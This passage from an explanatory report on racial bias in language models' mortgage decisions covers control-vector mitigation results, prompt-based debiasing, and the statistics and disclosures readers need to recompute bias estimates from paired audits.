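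The control vectors reduced the mean absolute gap by about a third on average and by 72% at best. For Llama 3.1 70B with full finances and implied race, the gap fell from 16.2 to 7.0 basis points. Nearly all of that model's original differences went against Black applicants, so its gap can be roughly compared with lenders'. It fell from 2.7 to 1.1 times Popick's adjusted figure, which makes the problem look nearly solved, but it is still 14 times the 0.5-basis-point benchmark, down from 32 times.

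The improvement may be smaller on new applications, because Cook and Kazinnik seem to have chosen the multiple using the same 197 applications on which they report the results. The method also changes how the model processes applications for only one racial group. To use it, a lender would have to know or guess each applicant's race and treat applications differently because of it, which US law generally forbids.

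In a test by Bowen and colleagues, telling GPT-4 Turbo to be unbiased cut its interest-rate gap by 60%, which is within the range of the control vectors' results. Cook and Kazinnik worry that such instructions only mask the problem. The two studies used different models, so their results don't show which method works better.

### What readers need to recompute the estimate

A single number such as "3 points" or "twice the human gap" prevents readers from trying another benchmark or scale. For a paired test of yes-or-no decisions, four counts solve most of this problem. In the invented mortgage audit of 2,000 applications, the model approved both copies of 1,590 applications, only the white-named copy of 100, only the Black-named copy of 40, and neither copy of 270. From these counts, anyone can calculate:

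- the gap, which is (100 − 40) ÷ 2,000, or 3 percentage points
- its standard error, which is √(140 − 60² ÷ 2,000) ÷ 2,000, or about 0.6 points
- the adverse impact ratio, which is 81.5 ÷ 84.5, or 0.96
- the rejection ratio, which is 18.5 ÷ 15.5, or 1.19
- the share of applications with two different answers, which is 7%

For interest rates or other amounts, it is best to publish the difference for every pair. Otherwise, readers need the average difference, its standard deviation and the number of pairs. Cook and Kazinnik report how many pairs got different rates, but their counts conflict. For Command R with full finances and implied race, the count is 101 of the 197 pairs in one table and 55 in another. Readers could find out which is right if they had the individual results.

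The report should also give the model's exact version, the date of the test, the full prompt, the settings, and the rule for turning scores into decisions. Without the full prompt, readers couldn't tell that Command R+'s gap depends heavily on the loan officer's race.

The benchmark should be reported as carefully as the model's results, including which two groups it compares, the years and products it covers, what it adjusts for, whether the price includes fees, and how uncertain it is. Naming the group and loan type beside the figure of 6.5 basis points would probably have exposed Cook and Kazinnik's mistake. For yes-or-no decisions, readers also need each group's rate, because a gap alone can't be converted into a ratio.

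Priest comes close to this standard by publishing the code, prompts and result files, and by marking which analyses came after the main results were known. Hurtado and Sakong have also published their code, so outsiders can check their method, but reproducing the 0.5-point gap requires access to confidential mortgage records.
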